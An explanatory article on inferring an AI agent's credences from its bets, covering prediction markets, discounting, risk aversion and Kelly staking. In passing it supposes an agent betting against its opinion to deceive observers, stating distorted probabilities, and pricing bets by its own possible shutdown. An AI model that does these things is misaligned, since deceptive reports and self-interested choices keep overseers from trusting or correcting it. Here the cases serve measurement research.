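# Inferring an AI agent's credences from its bets when payoffs carry time and risk costs

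## What does a bet reveal about a belief?

A credence is a degree of belief in a claim, from 0 (certain it is false) to 1 (certain it is true). We can infer an agent's credences from the prices it accepts and the sums it stakes when it bets. Philosophers and economists have inferred people's beliefs this way for about a century. More recently, researchers have begun to use a similar approach to study AI agents, which are language models that make decisions and carry them out.

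An agent that pays 70 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it rains tomorrow presumably thinks rain is at least 70% likely. But the price an agent will pay also depends on when the dollar arrives, how much risk the agent will accept, the cost of trading and what else the agent owns, so inferring its belief requires separating it from these factors.

### Contracts and prices

The ticket is a contract that pays one dollar if a named event happens and nothing otherwise. *Prediction Markets* (Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2004) calls this a "winner-take-all" contract. A YES contract pays if the event happens, and a NO contract pays if it doesn't. *The CFTC, Prediction Markets and Event Contracts*, a guide by the law firm Dechert, gives the example of a contract on whether more than 8 inches of snow will fall in New York City on March 15, 2026. If a buyer pays 75 cents for YES and ten inches fall, the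 buyer receives a dollar and the seller gets nothing. The seller in effect bought NO for 25 cents, because the two sides together put up the whole dollar.

Such contracts trade on exchanges called prediction markets. The contracts were rare in the United States until recently. *Prediction Markets for Those Who Don’t Predict (and Those Who Do)*, a memo from another law firm, Cleary Gottlieb, reports about five new contracts a year between 2006 and 2020, and about 1,600 in 2025.

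The implied probability is the price read directly as a probability, with no correction. For the snow contract it is 0.75. It need not match the credence of anyone in the market, though people often treat it as the market's forecast. In *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*, Manski (2004) showed that when traders disagree about the event and care only about their average payoff, a price above 0.5 means that most of them hold credences higher than the price. For example, if every trader has the same budget and spends all of it on the side that looks underpriced, a price of 75 cents means that three quarters of the traders have credences above 0.75. This is because a YES contract costs three times as much as a NO contract at that price, and each YES needs a matching NO, so three quarters of the money must go to YES.

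Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, replied that in a broad class of models the price usually lies close to the traders' average belief. But an observer can't infer one particular trader's credence from an average, and needs to look at that trader's own choices.

### The betting account of belief

Frank Ramsey in Cambridge and Bruno de Finetti in Italy independently came up with the idea of measuring belief by betting. Ramsey wrote "Truth and Probability" in 1926, but it only appeared in print in 1931, a year after his death. De Finetti published first, in 1930, and set out the theory at length in 1937.

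In a textbook chapter, *The subjective theory*, the philosopher Donald Gillies recounts how Ramsey settled on betting as a way to measure belief after ruling out two others. No instrument existed that could register belief through electrodes. Introspection would not work because people feel hardly anything about the beliefs they hold most firmly. Gillies gives the example of someone cutting a slice of bread, who is sure that it is food and not poison but feels nothing about it. Ramsey concluded that the degree of a belief is, roughly, "the extent to which we are prepared to act on it". Betting is one way of acting on a belief, and Ramsey thought people do it every day. In his view, a person who walks to the station is betting that the train will run.

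De Finetti defined a person's probability for an event as the rate p at which they would exchange a sum paid only if the event occurs for a sure payment of p times that sum. For a contract that pays one dollar if the event occurs, p is the price in dollars at which the person is indifferent between buying and selling.

The procedure has to stop the person from naming a price higher or lower than the one they think is right. In Gillies's version, a psychologist asks Mr B to name a price for a bet, then decides whether Mr B will buy or sell, and how much. Mr B would name a low price if he knew he was going to buy and a high one if he knew he was going to sell. Since he doesn't know which he will do, he does best to name the price he thinks is right. De Finetti had students do something similar with Italian football results and invited the porter to join in. The porter nearly always did best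 because he knew more about football.

If, and only if, prices chosen this way break the laws of probability, an opponent can assemble a set of bets that makes a profit whatever happens, called a Dutch book. Ramsey and de Finetti took this as the reason degrees of belief ought to obey those laws.

### Expected utility

De Finetti's early work used bets in money. Ramsey thought bets should be in utility, meaning how much an outcome is worth to the agent. The expected utility of an option is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the agent's credence in that outcome. An agent that maximises expected utility picks the option with the highest sum.

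Suppose an AI agent has 1,000 dollars and a credence of 0.80 in some event. Contracts on the event settle in one year, when winning contracts pay 1 dollar and losing contracts pay nothing. Assume for now that the agent loses nothing by waiting and values every dollar equally. A YES contract is then worth 0.80 × 1 + 0.20 × 0 = 0.80 dollars to the agent. It gains 10 cents on average if it buys at 70 cents and loses 10 cents on average if it buys at 90 cents. It is indifferent at 80 cents, its break-even price for YES. Its break-even price for NO is 20 cents.

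Ramsey's general formula covers agents that do not value money so evenly. Suppose an agent is indifferent between a sure outcome A and a gamble that gives B if the event happens and C if it does not. Then, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* sets it out,

credence = (u(A) − u(C)) / (u(B) − u(C)),

where u is the agent's utility function. Put in 80 cents for A, a dollar for B and nothing for C, with utility proportional to money, and the answer is 0.80. Now take a second agent that owns nothing and whose utility is the square root of the money it holds. It is indifferent between a free contract and a sure 64 cents, because the square root of 0.64 is 0.80. Its credence is also 0.80, yet an observer who assumed that utility was proportional to money would record 0.64.

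A single indifference therefore leaves both the credence and the utility function unknown. Ramsey proposed measuring utility first. He began with a proposition whose truth the agent does not care about for its own sake, such as that a coin will land heads. An experimenter offers the agent a choice between two bets. One gives a good prize on heads and a poor one on tails, and the other swaps the prizes. If the agent has no preference between the bets, its credence in heads is one half. A guaranteed sum that the agent finds as good as either bet must then lie halfway between the two prizes in utility. Repeating this with other prizes builds up a utility scale, and the formula then gives the agent's credence in any other proposition. Gillies thinks utility is almost impossible to measure satisfactorily in practice, and prefers money bets of a sensible size.

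### When the price equals the credence

A break-even price in money equals the agent's credence under five conditions:

1. The contract pays at once.
2. Value is linear in money, so that each further dollar is worth as much to the agent as the one before.
3. Trading costs nothing.
4. The agent has no prior stake in the outcome: nothing else it owns or wants depends on the event.
5. The agent cares about the payoff.

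The example agent does not meet the condition on timing, because its contract settles in a year. Bets on some claims never settle. Gillies holds that betting cannot measure belief in a universal scientific law. No number of confirming observations would oblige the other side to pay someone who bet that the law is true.

It is hard to set stakes small enough that the bettor values money linearly but large enough that the bettor cares about the payoff. A dollar is worth more to a pauper than to a billionaire, so how someone bets at large stakes depends on their wealth as well as their belief. De Finetti proposed keeping the prizes small, because the value of money is close to linear over small amounts. Ramsey objected that people may not bother about trifles. Gillies thinks there is usually a middle size, large enough to make the bettor think and small enough to do no financial damage. That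 seems right for a cooperative person with a known bank balance, but it is much less clear what the middle size would be for a language model.

Trading costs create a gap between the price at which an agent will buy a bet and the price at which it will sell, but such a gap doesn't always indicate trading costs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that an agent with an imprecise credence may also name two prices, or refuse to bet, in which case there is no single credence to recover.

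A prior stake matters because the event can change what the winnings are worth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a man in Britain who made a bet during the solar eclipse of August 1999 that would pay him a million pounds if the world ended. The price he paid does not measure how likely he thought this was, because he could not have spent the winnings. A bet can also affect whether the event happens. For example, someone who bets a large sum on sleeping well tonight may lie awake because of it.

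A bet reveals a belief only if the bettor cares about the payoff. Philosophers have imagined a Zen monk who has beliefs but no desires, and so would have no reason to prefer one bet to another. With people, an experimenter can usually assume that more money is better. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) decline to make any such assumption about language models, because they consider a specific utility function hard to justify for these models and credible incentives hard to create in a simulation.

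### Credence, stated probability and implied probability

The example agent has a credence of 0.80 in the event. Suppose someone asks it how likely the event is, and it gives a stated probability of 0.85. It then buys a YES contract at 70 cents, which corresponds to an implied probability of 0.70. The observer wants to know the credence, but only the stated and implied probabilities are on record.

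Asking an agent for its credences takes little effort, and stated probabilities are easy to check for accuracy. The usual measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. But the score does not measure sincerity, since an agent can sincerely report an inaccurate credence or state an accurate probability that plays no part in what it does.

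Stated probabilities are not always consistent with one another, either. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked fifteen models about the next day's return on various stocks and treated the answers as prices. In one especially bad case, a model gave 0.4000 and 0.3833 for two neighbouring ranges of return, and 0.8167 for the two ranges combined. Anyone who could buy the separate contracts at those prices and sell the combined one would make 3.34 cents per $1 contract whatever the stock did. Across the models, the guaranteed profit varied about a hundredfold, while Brier scores stayed between 0.197 and 0.216. Andrews and Sarkar describe this inconsistency as a property of the models' responses, which may not correspond to beliefs. Still, the three numbers in that example cannot all be credences of an agent whose beliefs obey the laws of probability.

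The main reason to study a model's choices instead of asking how likely it thinks something is is that its answer may have no connection to its other outputs. Yamin and colleagues note that fine-tuning could teach a model to state systematically distorted probabilities. They illustrate why this matters with a medical agent that fails to ask a patient follow-up questions. The agent may be overconfident about the diagnosis, or it may treat each question as a burden on the patient, and each explanation calls for a different fix.

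Yamin and colleagues tested models on diagnostic tasks, asking for a probability in one session and a decision in another. The decisions contained information about the true diagnosis that the stated probabilities did not, though the discrepancy was small for the strongest models. A stated probability is therefore evidence about a credence, and sometimes good evidence. Bets can also be misleading, because an agent may bet against its opinion to deceive observers.

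### What each kind of observation gives

Suppose all five conditions hold and an observer watches the example agent without knowing its credence. If the agent buys YES at 70 cents, the observer learns only that its credence is at least 0.70, because an agent with a credence of 0.99 would have bought too. If the agent refuses YES at 85 cents, its credence is at most 0.85. Buying NO at 15 cents gives the same upper limit, because the agent would do so only if its credence that the event won't happen were at least 0.15.

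The lower bound is more robust than the upper bound. Delay, fees and dislike of risk all lower what an agent will pay for YES, so an agent that buys at 70 cents despite them has a credence of at least 0.70. Refusing at 85 cents is weaker evidence of a credence below 0.85, because an agent with a credence of 0.90 might also refuse if the payout were a year away. Even the lower bound fails if the agent enjoys gambling for its own sake or wants the contract as insurance.

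A break-even price gives a point estimate of the agent's credence, so a price of 80 cents for a bet that pays $1 implies a credence of 0.80. The observer can ask for the price directly or find it through a series of offers, each of which halves the remaining range. Seven offers narrow the full range of 0 to 1 to a width of less than 0.01.

The size of a bet looks more informative than a yes or no, but reading it requires the utility function. If every dollar is worth the same to the agent, it will spend all 1,000 dollars on YES at any price below 80 cents, and the observer is back to a bound. Now suppose instead that its utility is the logarithm of its wealth, so that each further dollar is worth less than the one before. It then does best to bet the Kelly stake, the share of wealth that maximises the expected logarithm of wealth:

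share = (credence − price) / (1 − price).

At a price of 70 cents, the fraction is 0.10 / 0.30, or one third, so the agent spends about 333 dollars. An observer who knows that the utility is logarithmic can calculate the agent's credence as 0.70 + 1/3 × 0.30 = 0.80.

An observer who only guesses at an agent's utility function can badly misestimate its credence. Economists often write the strength of risk aversion as gamma, on a scale where logarithmic utility has a gamma of 1. A stake of 333 dollars at the same price would imply a credence of about 0.87 if the agent's gamma were 2, but about 0.75 if it were one half.

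## How does waiting for the payoff distort the implied probability?

The example agent has so far lost nothing by waiting a year for its dollar. Suppose instead that it can safely earn 10% a year on its money elsewhere. It can then turn 90.9 cents into a dollar by the settlement date, so it will pay at most 90.9 cents today for a sure dollar in a year. This is its discount factor, written D. At an interest rate of r a year, the discount factor for a wait of t years is

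D = 1 / (1 + r)^t.

If the agent buys a YES contract at price p, it gives up the 1.10 × p dollars it would otherwise have had in a year, and gets 0.80 dollars on average in return. The two are equal when p is 0.80 / 1.10, or 72.7 cents. In general,

break-even price = credence × D.

The agent thinks the event is 80% likely but pays at most 0.80 × 0.909, or 72.7 cents, for YES and 0.20 × 0.909, or 18.2 cents, for NO. The distortion grows with the wait. If the contract settled in five years, the discount factor D would be 0.62 and the agent would pay just under 50 cents for YES, as if it thought the event was about 50% likely.

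### Recovering the credence from both sides

Delay lowers what the agent will pay for either contract, so an observer who treats prices as probabilities will underestimate the agent's credence from the YES price and overestimate it from the NO price. Here the YES price implies a probability of 0.73 that the event will happen, while the NO price implies a probability of 0.18 that it won't, and therefore 0.82 that it will.

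The error is larger on the more expensive side of the bet. If an agent thinks an event is 5% likely, it will pay up to 4.5 cents for YES, which is nearly right. But it will pay only up to 86.4 cents for NO, which implies a 13.6% chance of the event, almost three times the agent's credence.

An observer who knows both break-even prices can remove the error. One YES and one NO together pay exactly a dollar whatever happens, so the two prices should add up to what the agent would pay for a sure dollar:

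credence × D + (1 − credence) × D = D.

Here the YES and NO prices sum to 0.727 + 0.182 = 0.909. Dividing the YES price by this sum gives the agent's credence, 0.727 / 0.909 = 0.80. The observer doesn't need to know the interest rate.

Knowing D also tightens the bounds from single choices. If D is 0.909, an agent that buys YES at 70 cents has a credence of at least 0.70 / 0.909, or 0.77.

The correction requires the agent's own two limits, and market prices can't replace them. *Whether Is Not When* (Fan, Sun and Zhao, 2026) describes how Polymarket, a large blockchain-based prediction market, lets anyone exchange a dollar for one YES and one NO. This keeps the two prices adding up to about a dollar however long the wait. A commenter on *Will Jesus Christ return in an election year?* (2025), a forum post about Polymarket, objected that a dollar due in a year should cost less than a dollar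 today.

Dividing by the sum gives the right probability only if the distortion multiplies both prices by the same factor. Another forum post, *How to Interpret Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, illustrates this with a bookmaker who adds a 5% margin to the prices on an event that is 95% likely. Dividing by the sum gives 95% if the bookmaker multiplies both prices by 1.05, but 93% if the bookmaker adds 2.5 cents to each. Discounting multiplies both prices by the same factor when both contracts settle on the same date.

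The agent's credences in the event and its failure must also add up to one. Andrews and Sarkar found that models' probabilities can fail to do so, and an observer could mistake a shortfall for discounting. The observer can check for this by separately asking the agent what it would pay for a sure dollar on the settlement date. If the answer differs from the sum of its YES and NO prices, something other than delay is affecting its bets.

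### Reasons for discounting

An agent may discount a late payoff because it could earn a return elsewhere in the meantime. It may also be impatient, preferring a dollar now to a dollar later even if it had nowhere to invest it. Or it may doubt that it will ever receive the money, because the platform might fail or the operator might switch the agent off before the payout.

Different combinations of outside return and platform risk can produce almost the same discount factor, D. If the agent could earn 5% elsewhere and thought the platform had a 4.5% chance of failing within the year, D would be 0.952 × 0.955, or about 0.91. That is almost exactly the D of an agent that trusts the platform completely and could earn 10% elsewhere.

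The chance of being switched off affects an agent's bets more like impatience than like platform failure. After a shutdown, the agent can't use the proceeds of either a bond or a bet, so this risk gives it no reason to prefer the bond. The risk lowers the price the agent will pay for a bet only if the agent has something to spend the money on now. An agent that trades for a user who will collect the winnings anyway has no reason to discount for its own shutdown.

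The two-sided correction removes all these influences without identifying them, as long as they affect YES and NO equally, but they may not. Suppose the contract is on whether the operator will shut the agent down within the year, and the agent values only money it can use itself. It will pay almost nothing for YES even if it is nearly certain of being shut down. Dividing its YES price by the sum of its YES and NO prices would then give a credence close to zero.

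The correction also leaves out the chance that the platform pays the wrong side. A commenter on *Will Jesus Christ return in an election year?* reports that Polymarket settled a contract on a minerals deal with Ukraine as YES although there had been no deal. If the example agent expected such a mistake 2% of the time, it would value YES at 78.8 cents and NO at 21.2 cents before discounting. The two values still add up to a dollar, so dividing the YES value by the sum gives 0.79 instead of 0.80.

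D can also change while beliefs stay the same. According to *Will Jesus Christ return in an election year?*, contracts on Kamala Harris winning safe Republican states such as Kentucky rose from about 0.3 cents in late October 2024 to about 1.5 cents on election day. The post attributes the rise to NO holders selling to get cash for other election bets. An observer should therefore measure an agent's D at the time it bets.

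### Contracts that can pay early

Many contracts are bets on whether something will happen by a certain date. Polymarket had a contract on whether the United States would strike Iran by December 31, 2026. The strike came on February 28, which settled the contract as YES ten months before its deadline. If there had been no strike, buyers of NO would have had to wait until the end of the year to be paid.

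The two sides of such a contract have different discount factors, so the sum of their prices no longer equals either factor. Suppose the example agent has a credence of 0.80 that an event will happen within a year, and thinks it is equally likely to happen on any given day if it hasn't happened already. Because YES would probably pay early, the agent will give up to 77.2 cents for it, while its limit for NO is still 18.2 cents. Dividing the YES price by the sum now gives 0.81, which is slightly too high. If the deadline were five years away and the agent had a credence of 0.80 that the event would happen by then, the same calculation would give 0.84.

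The observer can avoid this problem by using the NO price, because NO can pay only at the deadline. The observer first asks what the agent would pay now for a sure dollar on that date. The answer, $0.909, gives a discount factor D of 0.909. With a NO price of $0.182, the agent's credence in YES is 1 − 0.182 / 0.909 = 0.80.

To use the YES price instead, the observer would have to know when the agent expects the event. The observer could infer this from the agent's prices for contracts with different deadlines. Fan and colleagues did this with Polymarket's prices. A week before the strike on Iran, the contract for a strike by February 28 traded at 20 cents and the one for December 31 at 75 cents. Dividing the first price by the second gives a 27% chance that a strike, if it came by December 31, would come by February 28. This calculation ignores the time value of money, which an observer of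 a single agent would have to include.

Contracts with a deadline also lose value when nothing happens. *ForesightFlow* (2026) models the price of such a contract as one that falls as the deadline approaches and jumps to a dollar if the event occurs. In the one-year example, six uneventful months would lower the agent's credence from 0.80 to 0.55. If the contract instead had a fixed settlement date and the agent's credence stayed at 0.80, the agent's limit for YES would rise from 72.7 to 76.3 cents over six months, only because the wait had become shorter. An observer who ignored the shorter wait would mistake this rise for growing confidence.

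### Long-dated contracts on Intrade

Page and Clemen (2013), in *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?*, model a whole market of traders who care only about their average payoff but discount late payments. A trader buys YES only if their credence in the event is above the YES price divided by the discount factor D, and buys NO only if their credence that the event won't happen is above the NO price divided by D. Traders who meet neither condition don't bet.

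Suppose D is 0.909 and YES trades at 80 cents. A trader then needs a credence above 0.88 to buy YES, or below 0.78 to buy NO. Discounting therefore stops traders with credences between 0.80 and 0.88 from buying YES, and those with credences between 0.78 and 0.80 from buying NO. Under fairly general assumptions about how beliefs are spread, YES loses more buyers than NO, so its price falls towards 50 cents. When YES trades below 50 cents, NO loses more buyers and the YES price rises. The example agent, whose credence is 0.80, would buy neither side at any YES price between 72.7 and 81.8 cents.

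Page and Clemen then looked at more than 500,000 trades in 1,787 markets on the exchange Intrade. Events priced at 20 cents happened 15.3% of the time, and events priced at 80 cents happened 87.4% of the time. Prices were therefore too close to 50 cents, as the model predicts, and the bias was stronger when more than 100 days remained. It was also stronger for political events, where the figures were 10.9% and 92.8%.

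Discounting probably explains only part of this. If traders' beliefs were accurate and delay were the only distortion, a price of 80 cents for an event that happens 87.4% of the time would require a D of about 0.92. That is a steep discount for markets that lasted 205 days on average. Page and Clemen note that limited budgets and risk aversion can also push prices towards 50 cents, and that traders may know less about distant events.

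Page and Clemen's model also fails near the extremes. No trader in it would pay more for a contract than the present value of its payoff, which is about 95 cents for $1 due in a year at 5% interest, but some traders on Intrade did pay more. Page and Clemen suggest that these traders may have enjoyed gambling or wanted to influence the price. If so, the traders' bets are poor evidence of what they believed, and correcting for delay won't fix that.

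More recent data show that the bias depends on the market's subject. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) analysed 353 million trades on Polymarket and Kalshi, a rival exchange. Prices in political markets were still too close to 50 cents, but prices in short-term weather markets were too far from it, which delay can't explain.

### Estimating the discount on Polymarket

If nobody doubts that a contract will pay, its price should be D. Gebele and Matthes used this idea to estimate discounting on Polymarket in *When Certainty Is Not Worth It* (2026). Their main example is a contract on whether Jesus Christ would return in 2025. NO traded at about 96 cents for months, which implies a 4% chance of his return if the price is taken as a probability. But someone who bought NO at 96 cents had to wait most of a year to earn 4.2%. Bloomberg reported the annual gain as 5.5% (*Bet Against Christ’s Return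 Pays 5.5% Annual Gain on Polymarket*, 2026). Even traders who were certain of the outcome had little reason to push the price much higher, because they could earn similar returns elsewhere.

Gebele and Matthes looked for contracts in which one side had stayed at 90 cents or more for seven days in a row and had not later fallen sharply. They grouped the prices by time left until settlement and took a value at or near the top of each group as D, reasoning that the highest prices reflect the least doubt. They tried three cut-offs, which gave average discount rates of 3.06%, 4.36% and 6.89% a year. They divided prices by the estimated D and capped the result at one.

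Before the correction, the average gap between payout and price for contracts that traded at 90 cents or more grew by about 1.7 cents for every 100 days left until settlement. The correction reduced this growth by 48%, 60% or 88%, depending on the cut-off. When D was estimated from four fifths of the events and applied to the rest, the reductions were between 56% and 93%.

The correction also brought prices closer to how often events happened, especially for long waits:

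| Time to settlement | Reduction in calibration error | Reduction in Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0–30 days | 1% | 0.2% |
| 30–60 days | 5% | 0.3% |
| 60–120 days | 12% | 0.3% |
| 120–180 days | 12% | 0.8% |
| Over 180 days | 20% | 0.6% |

Calibration error here is the average squared gap between the prices and how often the events occurred. The Brier score barely improved because it also depends on how hard the events are to predict, which a correction for delay can't change.

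### Doubt that looks like discounting

The main weakness of this method is that a little doubt about the outcome lowers a price just as discounting does. A price of 96 cents could mean that D is 0.96 and traders are certain, or that D is 0.98 and they see a 2% chance of losing. If traders have more doubts about distant events, the method will wrongly attribute the lower prices to a larger discount.

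Gebele and Matthes acknowledge that leftover doubt makes their discount rates too high. The 88% figure is less convincing than the 48% figure because it uses prices further below the top of each group, which are likely to reflect more doubt. Testing the correction on separate events doesn't solve the problem, because doubt could grow with time in both sets. Leaving out contracts that later fell sharply relies on hindsight, and may make the remaining contracts look safer than traders could have known them to be.

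Gebele and Matthes checked some of the contracts by hand, including one on whether the Earth is flat and another on whether the United States would default on its debt by 2027. Insurance against an American default cost about 0.15% a year, so traders presumably had little doubt about the outcome of the default contract.

They also found discounts after outcomes were known. Polymarket takes at least two hours to confirm a result, and some holders of winning contracts sold them for 99.9 cents instead of waiting for the full dollar. Almost no doubt remained about those events, so the sellers were paying to get their cash sooner. But most of these waits lasted hours or days, so the sales provide little evidence about discounts over a year.

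Even the price of the contract on the Second Coming reflects more than discounting. Gizmodo's *Checking in on Polymarket* reports that the odds in the 2026 version rose after people began betting in a separate market on whether those odds would go above 5%. Someone could buy YES in the first market to raise the odds and win a bet in the second.

An observer studying a single AI agent can avoid much of this difficulty by asking the agent its price for a sure dollar. The agent may doubt that the platform will pay, but that doubt also applies to the contract, so D should include it.

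### Paying interest during the wait

If delay causes the discount, paying interest on the money tied up in a bet should reduce it. Kalshi began paying 4.05% annual interest on cash and open positions in October 2024, and the rate later listed on its help page was 3.50%. Gebele and Matthes found that near-certain contracts traded closer to a dollar on Kalshi than on Polymarket at most horizons. The two exchanges also differ in their users, fees and contracts, so interest may not be the reason.

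Polymarket has another way of releasing money early. In a race with three candidates, at most one of the first two can win, so someone who holds a NO contract on each is sure of at least a dollar. In some markets, Polymarket lets the holder swap the two contracts for a dollar now and a YES contract on the third candidate. The holder then has to wait for settlement only on the YES contract.

Gebele and Matthes calculate that this spreads the discount over several contracts. If D is 0.96 and there are five candidates, NO contracts on four with no chance of winning should trade at about 99 cents each instead of 96. Near-certain contracts did trade closer to a dollar in these markets, especially when there were many candidates. This is consistent with tied-up money causing the discount, though races with more candidates may also contain more who are certain to lose.

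Maresca (2026), in *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?*, tested the effect of interest in simulated markets, holding everything else constant. In each market, ten agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 started with $10,000 each and traded contracts on an event whose true probability was 5% or 95%. Each agent saw 200 random draws from that probability as evidence. The event settled in either four days or two years. Agents could invest their unspent cash, earning 8% over two years from a safe investment or an average of 20% from a risky one.

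The longer wait increased the average error of the final price by only 0.72 percentage points, although a standard model of discounting predicted about 6 points. Paying interest on the contracts removed about 83% of the increase.

The effect on how much the agents bet was much larger. They finished with 74.9% of their wealth in contracts when the event was four days away, but only 16.9% when it was two years away. Paying interest raised the two-year figure to 61.6%. Maresca had told the agents to maximise their final wealth, so these results show how they followed that instruction, not how patient the model is by itself. The agents' evidence about the event was equally good in every condition, but an observer who judged their confidence from the size of their bets, without allowing for the wait, would have concluded that the agents in the two-year markets were far less sure.

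## How does risk aversion distort the implied probability?

A risk-averse agent prefers a sure sum to a gamble with the same average payoff, so it may turn down a bet it expects to profit from. To isolate this distortion, suppose contracts pay at once and the agent has no other stake in the event. The example agent still has 1,000 dollars and a credence of 0.80.

### Small stakes and large ones

In expected utility theory, risk aversion comes from the falling value of extra money. Losing a dollar costs the agent more utility than gaining a dollar adds, but over very small sums the difference vanishes. If the agent buys n contracts at price q, its expected utility is

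credence × u(W + n(1 − q)) + (1 − credence) × u(W − nq),

where W is its wealth. As n grows from zero, this changes at a rate of u′(W) × (credence − q), where u′(W) is the value of an extra dollar at the agent's current wealth. The rate is positive whenever the price is below the credence, however risk-averse the agent is. For a tiny stake, then, the break-even price equals the credence. Rabin (2000), in *Diminishing Marginal Utility of Wealth Cannot Explain Risk Aversion*, credits the general result to the economist Kenneth Arrow: an agent with a smooth utility function will always take a small enough stake in a bet with a positive average payoff.

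The distortion grows with the stake. Suppose the example agent has logarithmic utility and a seller offers it a block of contracts, all or none. It will pay up to 79.99 cents for a single contract, 79.2 cents each for 100, and 67.5 cents each for 1,000. For small blocks, the shortfall per contract is about

gamma × n × credence × (1 − credence) / (2W),

so it doubles if the block doubles or if the agent's wealth halves. The agent in the first section with square-root utility valued a contract at only 64 cents because it owned nothing else, which made one dollar a large gamble. With 1,000 dollars in hand, it would have paid almost 80 cents.

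### From the stake to the credence

An agent that can choose how much to bet keeps buying until another contract would no longer raise its expected utility, which happens when its break-even price for that contract falls to the market price. If the example agent stops buying at a market price of 60 cents, its break-even price for another contract is 60 cents, although its credence is still 0.80. Economists call 0.60 the agent's risk-neutral probability, meaning the credence that would explain the price if the agent cared only about its average payoff.

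At the stopping point, the expected gain in utility from one more contract equals the expected loss:

credence × (1 − q) × v(win) = (1 − credence) × q × v(lose),

where v is the value of an extra dollar to the agent after it wins or loses. Economists often assume constant relative risk aversion, under which an agent stakes the same share of its wealth whether it is rich or poor. The value of an extra dollar is then wealth to the power −gamma, and rearranging gives

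odds of credence = odds of price × (wealth if it wins / wealth if it loses)^gamma,

where the odds of a probability p are p / (1 − p). An agent that spends a share f of its wealth ends up with 1 − f + f/q times that wealth if it wins and 1 − f times if it loses.

Suppose the agent spends half of its 1,000 dollars on YES at 60 cents. It gets 833 contracts, and ends up with 1,333 dollars if the event happens and 500 if it doesn't, a ratio of 2.67. The price implies odds of 0.60 / 0.40, or 1.5. If gamma is 1, the agent's own odds are 1.5 × 2.67 = 4, which is a credence of 0.80. The same bet implies a credence of 0.71 if gamma is 0.5, 0.91 if gamma is 2, and 0.97 if gamma is 3.

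Wolfers and Zitzewitz give the same relation in the other direction, from belief to stake. They also list the stakes for several other utility functions, each of which would need its own conversion from stake to belief.

The observer must also know what the agent counts as its wealth. An AI agent might manage a 1,000-dollar account for a user who owns 100,000 dollars in total. If the agent maximises the expected logarithm of the user's total wealth, a 500-dollar stake is half a percent of that wealth, and the bet implies a credence of 0.602 instead of the 0.80 it would imply if the agent counted only the account.

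### Kelly stakes and fractions of them

The 500-dollar bet is the Kelly stake for a credence of 0.80, because (0.80 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) is one half. A bettor might choose it because, over a long series of bets, a Kelly bettor almost certainly ends up richer than an otherwise identical bettor who uses another rule (Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock, 2012, *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*). Betting everything on each favourable gamble gives the highest average profit but almost certainly ends in bankruptcy.

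A bettor who follows the Kelly rule bets as if their credence were accurate, and can lose money if it isn't. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (Gu, Kagan and colleagues, 2026) constructs an event with three outcomes on which a forecaster has a better expected Brier score than the market but would still lose 28% of its money on average by betting the Kelly stakes. Cautious traders therefore bet only a fraction of the Kelly stake. Most implementations of the rule do this, according to *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of trading agents built on language models.

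*Beyond Forecasting* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) describes one example, Raven-Agent, which trades on Polymarket. Its forecasting module, which can be a language model, supplies a probability. Fixed code then stakes a quarter of the Kelly amount, because the probability is only an estimate, and reduces the stake further if the market is thin or the bet would exceed a cap.

Suppose the example agent's operator tells it to bet a quarter of the Kelly stake. At 60 cents, it spends 125 dollars. An observer who takes this for a full Kelly stake will calculate a credence of 0.60 + 0.125 × 0.40, or 0.65. Beygelzimer and colleagues showed that an agent betting a fraction k of the Kelly stake always bets exactly like a full Kelly bettor whose belief is

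k × credence + (1 − k) × price.

The weighted average, 0.65, could be the agent's actual credence. An agent that treats the market price as evidence might give its own view a weight of one quarter and the price a weight of three quarters, which would be reasonable if the market had seen three times as much evidence as the agent. In that case, 0.80 is only what the agent believed before it saw the price. If the agent instead cuts its bet to a quarter just as a safety margin, its credence is 0.80. The agent stakes 125 dollars in both cases.

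With Raven-Agent, the observer can read the rule in the code and multiply the stake by four before converting it to a probability. The result is the probability that the forecasting module supplied, or a lower bound on it if a cap reduced the stake.

Language models that choose their own stakes may not follow a fixed rule for sizing them. In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026), Gemini bet an average of $84 from a $100 budget, while Claude tended to bet more when it was less confident. Grok's stakes rose with its confidence (a correlation of 0.85), which the paper describes as Kelly-like. But a Kelly stake depends on the gap between credence and price, and Grok's stakes were only weakly correlated with that gap (0.13).

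### Separating credence from risk aversion

A single stake gives the observer one equation with two unknowns, the agent's credence and its gamma. A 500-dollar bet at 60 cents could come from a bold agent that is fairly confident or a cautious one that is nearly certain. These agents would respond differently to a second price:

| Gamma | Credence implied by 500 dollars at 60 cents | Stake the same agent would choose at 70 cents |
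|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.71 | $67 |
| 1 | 0.80 | $333 |
| 2 | 0.91 | $443 |
| 3 | 0.97 | $477 |

If the agent spends 333 dollars at 70 cents, its gamma is 1 and its credence is 0.80. This inference assumes that the agent makes both bets from the same starting wealth and holds no contracts from the first when it makes the second. It also assumes that the agent's credence stays the same, though the agent might take a higher price as evidence that the event is more likely.

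A second price can also reveal a fractional Kelly rule. The agent betting a quarter of the Kelly stake would spend 125 dollars at 60 cents and 83 dollars at 70 cents. An observer who took these for full Kelly stakes would infer credences of 0.65 and 0.725. This apparent credence rises by three quarters as much as the price, so it is a weighted average, with three quarters of the weight on the price and one quarter on the agent's actual credence, which must be 0.80. An observer who mistakenly fitted a constant gamma to the two stakes would get a gamma of 4.8 and a credence of 0.81, so in this case the wrong model causes only a small error in the credence.

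The observer can instead measure gamma by offering the agent a bet whose probability it knows. Suppose a ticket pays $1 with 80% probability. If the agent spends half its wealth on these tickets at 60 cents each, its gamma is 1, and the observer can use that value to interpret its other bets.

Andersen, Fountain and colleagues (2009), in *Eliciting Beliefs*, estimated people's risk attitudes and beliefs together. They used choices between lotteries with known chances and bets on uncertain claims, such as Brazil winning the 2006 football World Cup. The estimated beliefs depended heavily on which model of choice they assumed.

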